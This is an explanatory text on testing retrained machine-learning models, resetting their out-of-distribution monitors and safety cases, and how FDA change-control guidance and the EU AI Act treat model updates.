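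Forecasting how a model will age requires records of past ageing, which a team with its first model doesn't have. The main experiments used records from about seven earlier periods, although UPF also did well with fewer. Such records also can't show that a retailer is about to change its packaging. A sensible policy for most teams is to review the cost comparison at fixed dates, and sooner if an alarm goes off.

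### Testing the new model

| Test set | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases of the targeted failure | Whether the model learned what the new labels were meant to teach | Damage elsewhere |
| Random sample of live cases | Whether errors in service will fall | Rare failures |
| Old test set | Whether the model has lost an earlier ability | The new conditions |

The engineers should set aside the targeted cases before training and split them by day or by sender, for the same reason as when testing an alarm. If the rule has changed, they should also relabel the old test set.

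The random sample gives the strongest evidence of whether retraining helped, and both models should classify the same cases. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 random parcels wrong. The new one corrects 30 of these errors and makes 10 new ones, so it gets 30 wrong. The gain is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Testing each model on its own sample of 1,000 would widen the margin to about 1.7 points. Someone should also look at the 10 new errors, because if they all involve glassware, they may cost more than the 30 corrections save.

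Retraining can make a model less accurate for one group of people even when its average accuracy doesn't fall. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hiring tool that an employer regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. Each retraining may slightly shift the tool's accuracy between demographic groups, so checking the new model requires comparing its accuracy with the old model's for each group.

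Reusing the cases that the old model was unsure about as a test set, because they already have labels, makes the new model look better than it is. For example, a model retrained from a different random start would appear to improve on these cases even if it were no better overall.

| | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 parcels the old model was unsure about | 300 (30%) | 220 (22%) |
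| The other 9,000 | 200 (2.2%) | 280 (3.1%) |
| All 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

Selecting test cases by the old model's uncertainty picks out the cases that model handles worst. Some of these are hard for any model, but others were hard only because of how that training run went. The new model has its own weak cases, and most of them are among the 9,000 that this test leaves out, so the test favours the new model. It does so even more if the new training data came from the same selection, as in NVIDIA's night-time comparison.

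### Resetting the monitor

Confidence and distance scores come from the model, so retraining changes their scale. Suppose the operator set an alarm for confidence below 0.60, and the old model scored 5% of familiar parcels below that threshold. If the new model scores only 1% of them below it, alarms on familiar parcels fall by 80%, whether or not errors have fallen.

After every update the operator therefore has to recompute the thresholds, the calibration temperature, the class means or stored features behind any distance score, and the reference error rate and confidence for the stream tests. The reference data should include the paper packaging, or the stream test will keep reporting a shift the model has already learned to handle. The data should exclude images the model trained on, because its confidence is usually higher on those and a threshold based on them would be too strict for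 ordinary parcels.

Separate detectors, which Hodge and colleagues call wrappers, need refitting as well, since they are often specific to one model.

Retraining a model may also affect other systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates the risk of surgery and a second, which raises alarms on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alert thresholds, tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones. The supplier recalibrates the first model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The same score now refers to a different mix of patients, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

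Training on flagged cases can also stop them from being flagged while the model still gets them wrong. A nearest-neighbour score falls once similar images are in the training set, whether or not the model has learned to classify them. Ensemble members trained on the same wrong labels will agree with one another. A model can become confident about truly ambiguous parcels.

Even successful retraining mainly fixes the errors that the trigger could detect. In the earlier example of a weekly random sample, a system made 6,400 errors and its trigger flagged 1,600 of them. If retraining removes 1,200 of the flagged errors and none of the others, flagged errors fall by 75% but total errors fall by only 19%. The trigger then flags 400 of the remaining 5,200 errors, or 8%, compared with 25% before.

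To check for this, the operator can run the old model and its monitor in the background alongside the new ones for a week, without using their outputs, and label a random hundred of the cases that only the old monitor flags. If the new model gets few of them wrong, those cases no longer need flagging. If it gets nearly as many wrong as the old model did, the update has removed the warnings but few of the errors.

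### OOD detection in the safety case

Updating a system that can injure people also affects the documented argument that it is safe. Hodge and colleagues trace the role of OOD detection in that argument over the system's lifetime.

| Stage | Use of OOD detection |
|---|---|
| Specification | Define the intended operating conditions, and the error rates the detector must meet |
| Data management | Find gaps and wrong labels in the data |
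| Learning and verification | Find conditions that the model handles badly, and help decide whether it is ready for release |
| Operation | Detect strange inputs, shifts and new situations, and start a fallback or an update |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. An input can be unfamiliar because it lies outside this domain, as a Chinese road sign does for a car built for Europe. The response in that case is to restrict where the car drives. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may hold too few pictures of it, so engineers need to collect more. The way engineers set up the training may also keep the model from learning a sign that was in the data, which calls for changing the training.

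Hodge and colleagues note that when engineers find conditions that the data cover poorly, they currently tend to refine the requirements or narrow the domain. Withdrawal can therefore be partial, for example by barring a car from driving at night until a better model is ready.

They also expect most lasting shifts to require full retraining and a return to the specification stage. But Podkopaev and Ramdas describe harmless shifts that need no new model. Even after a harmless shift, the specification may need revising, because a safety case covers only the conditions it names. For example, a safety case that doesn't list a country doesn't cover driving there, even if the car drives well.

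### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

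The current version of the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) dates from August 18, 2025. It follows a version that *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates to December 4, 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance is not legally enforceable. A plan has to be in place before the alarm goes off, so it suits foreseeable updates, such as retraining for a new scanner. Some changes still require a new submission, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance for identifying them.

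The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and many AI medical devices. These providers must pass a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's published text of *Article 43*, which predates amendments of July 2026, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to a system that keeps learning in use if the provider decided on and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* lists a new software architecture as a change that may affect compliance, so replacing a network's design carries more legal risk than retraining it.

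EU law is unclear on whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification. According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whether a yearly retraining qualifies may depend on how broadly that assessment described future updates. CERRE also suggests that regulators consider changes to safety thresholds, so resetting a monitor's threshold could matter legally. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

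The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. The regulation's explanation of this rule doesn't say whether retraining an unchanged network on new data would count as a significant change.

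The start date of the duty to monitor systems after sale is less certain. *Article 113*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't list this duty among the postponed parts, so the general start date of August 2, 2026 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in many regulated products. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, so it is unclear how much monitoring the duty can require before those parts apply.

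*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibrated risk model would probably need no new assessment if its supplier had planned the update, but the supplier would still have to check how the new scores affect the ward's alarm.
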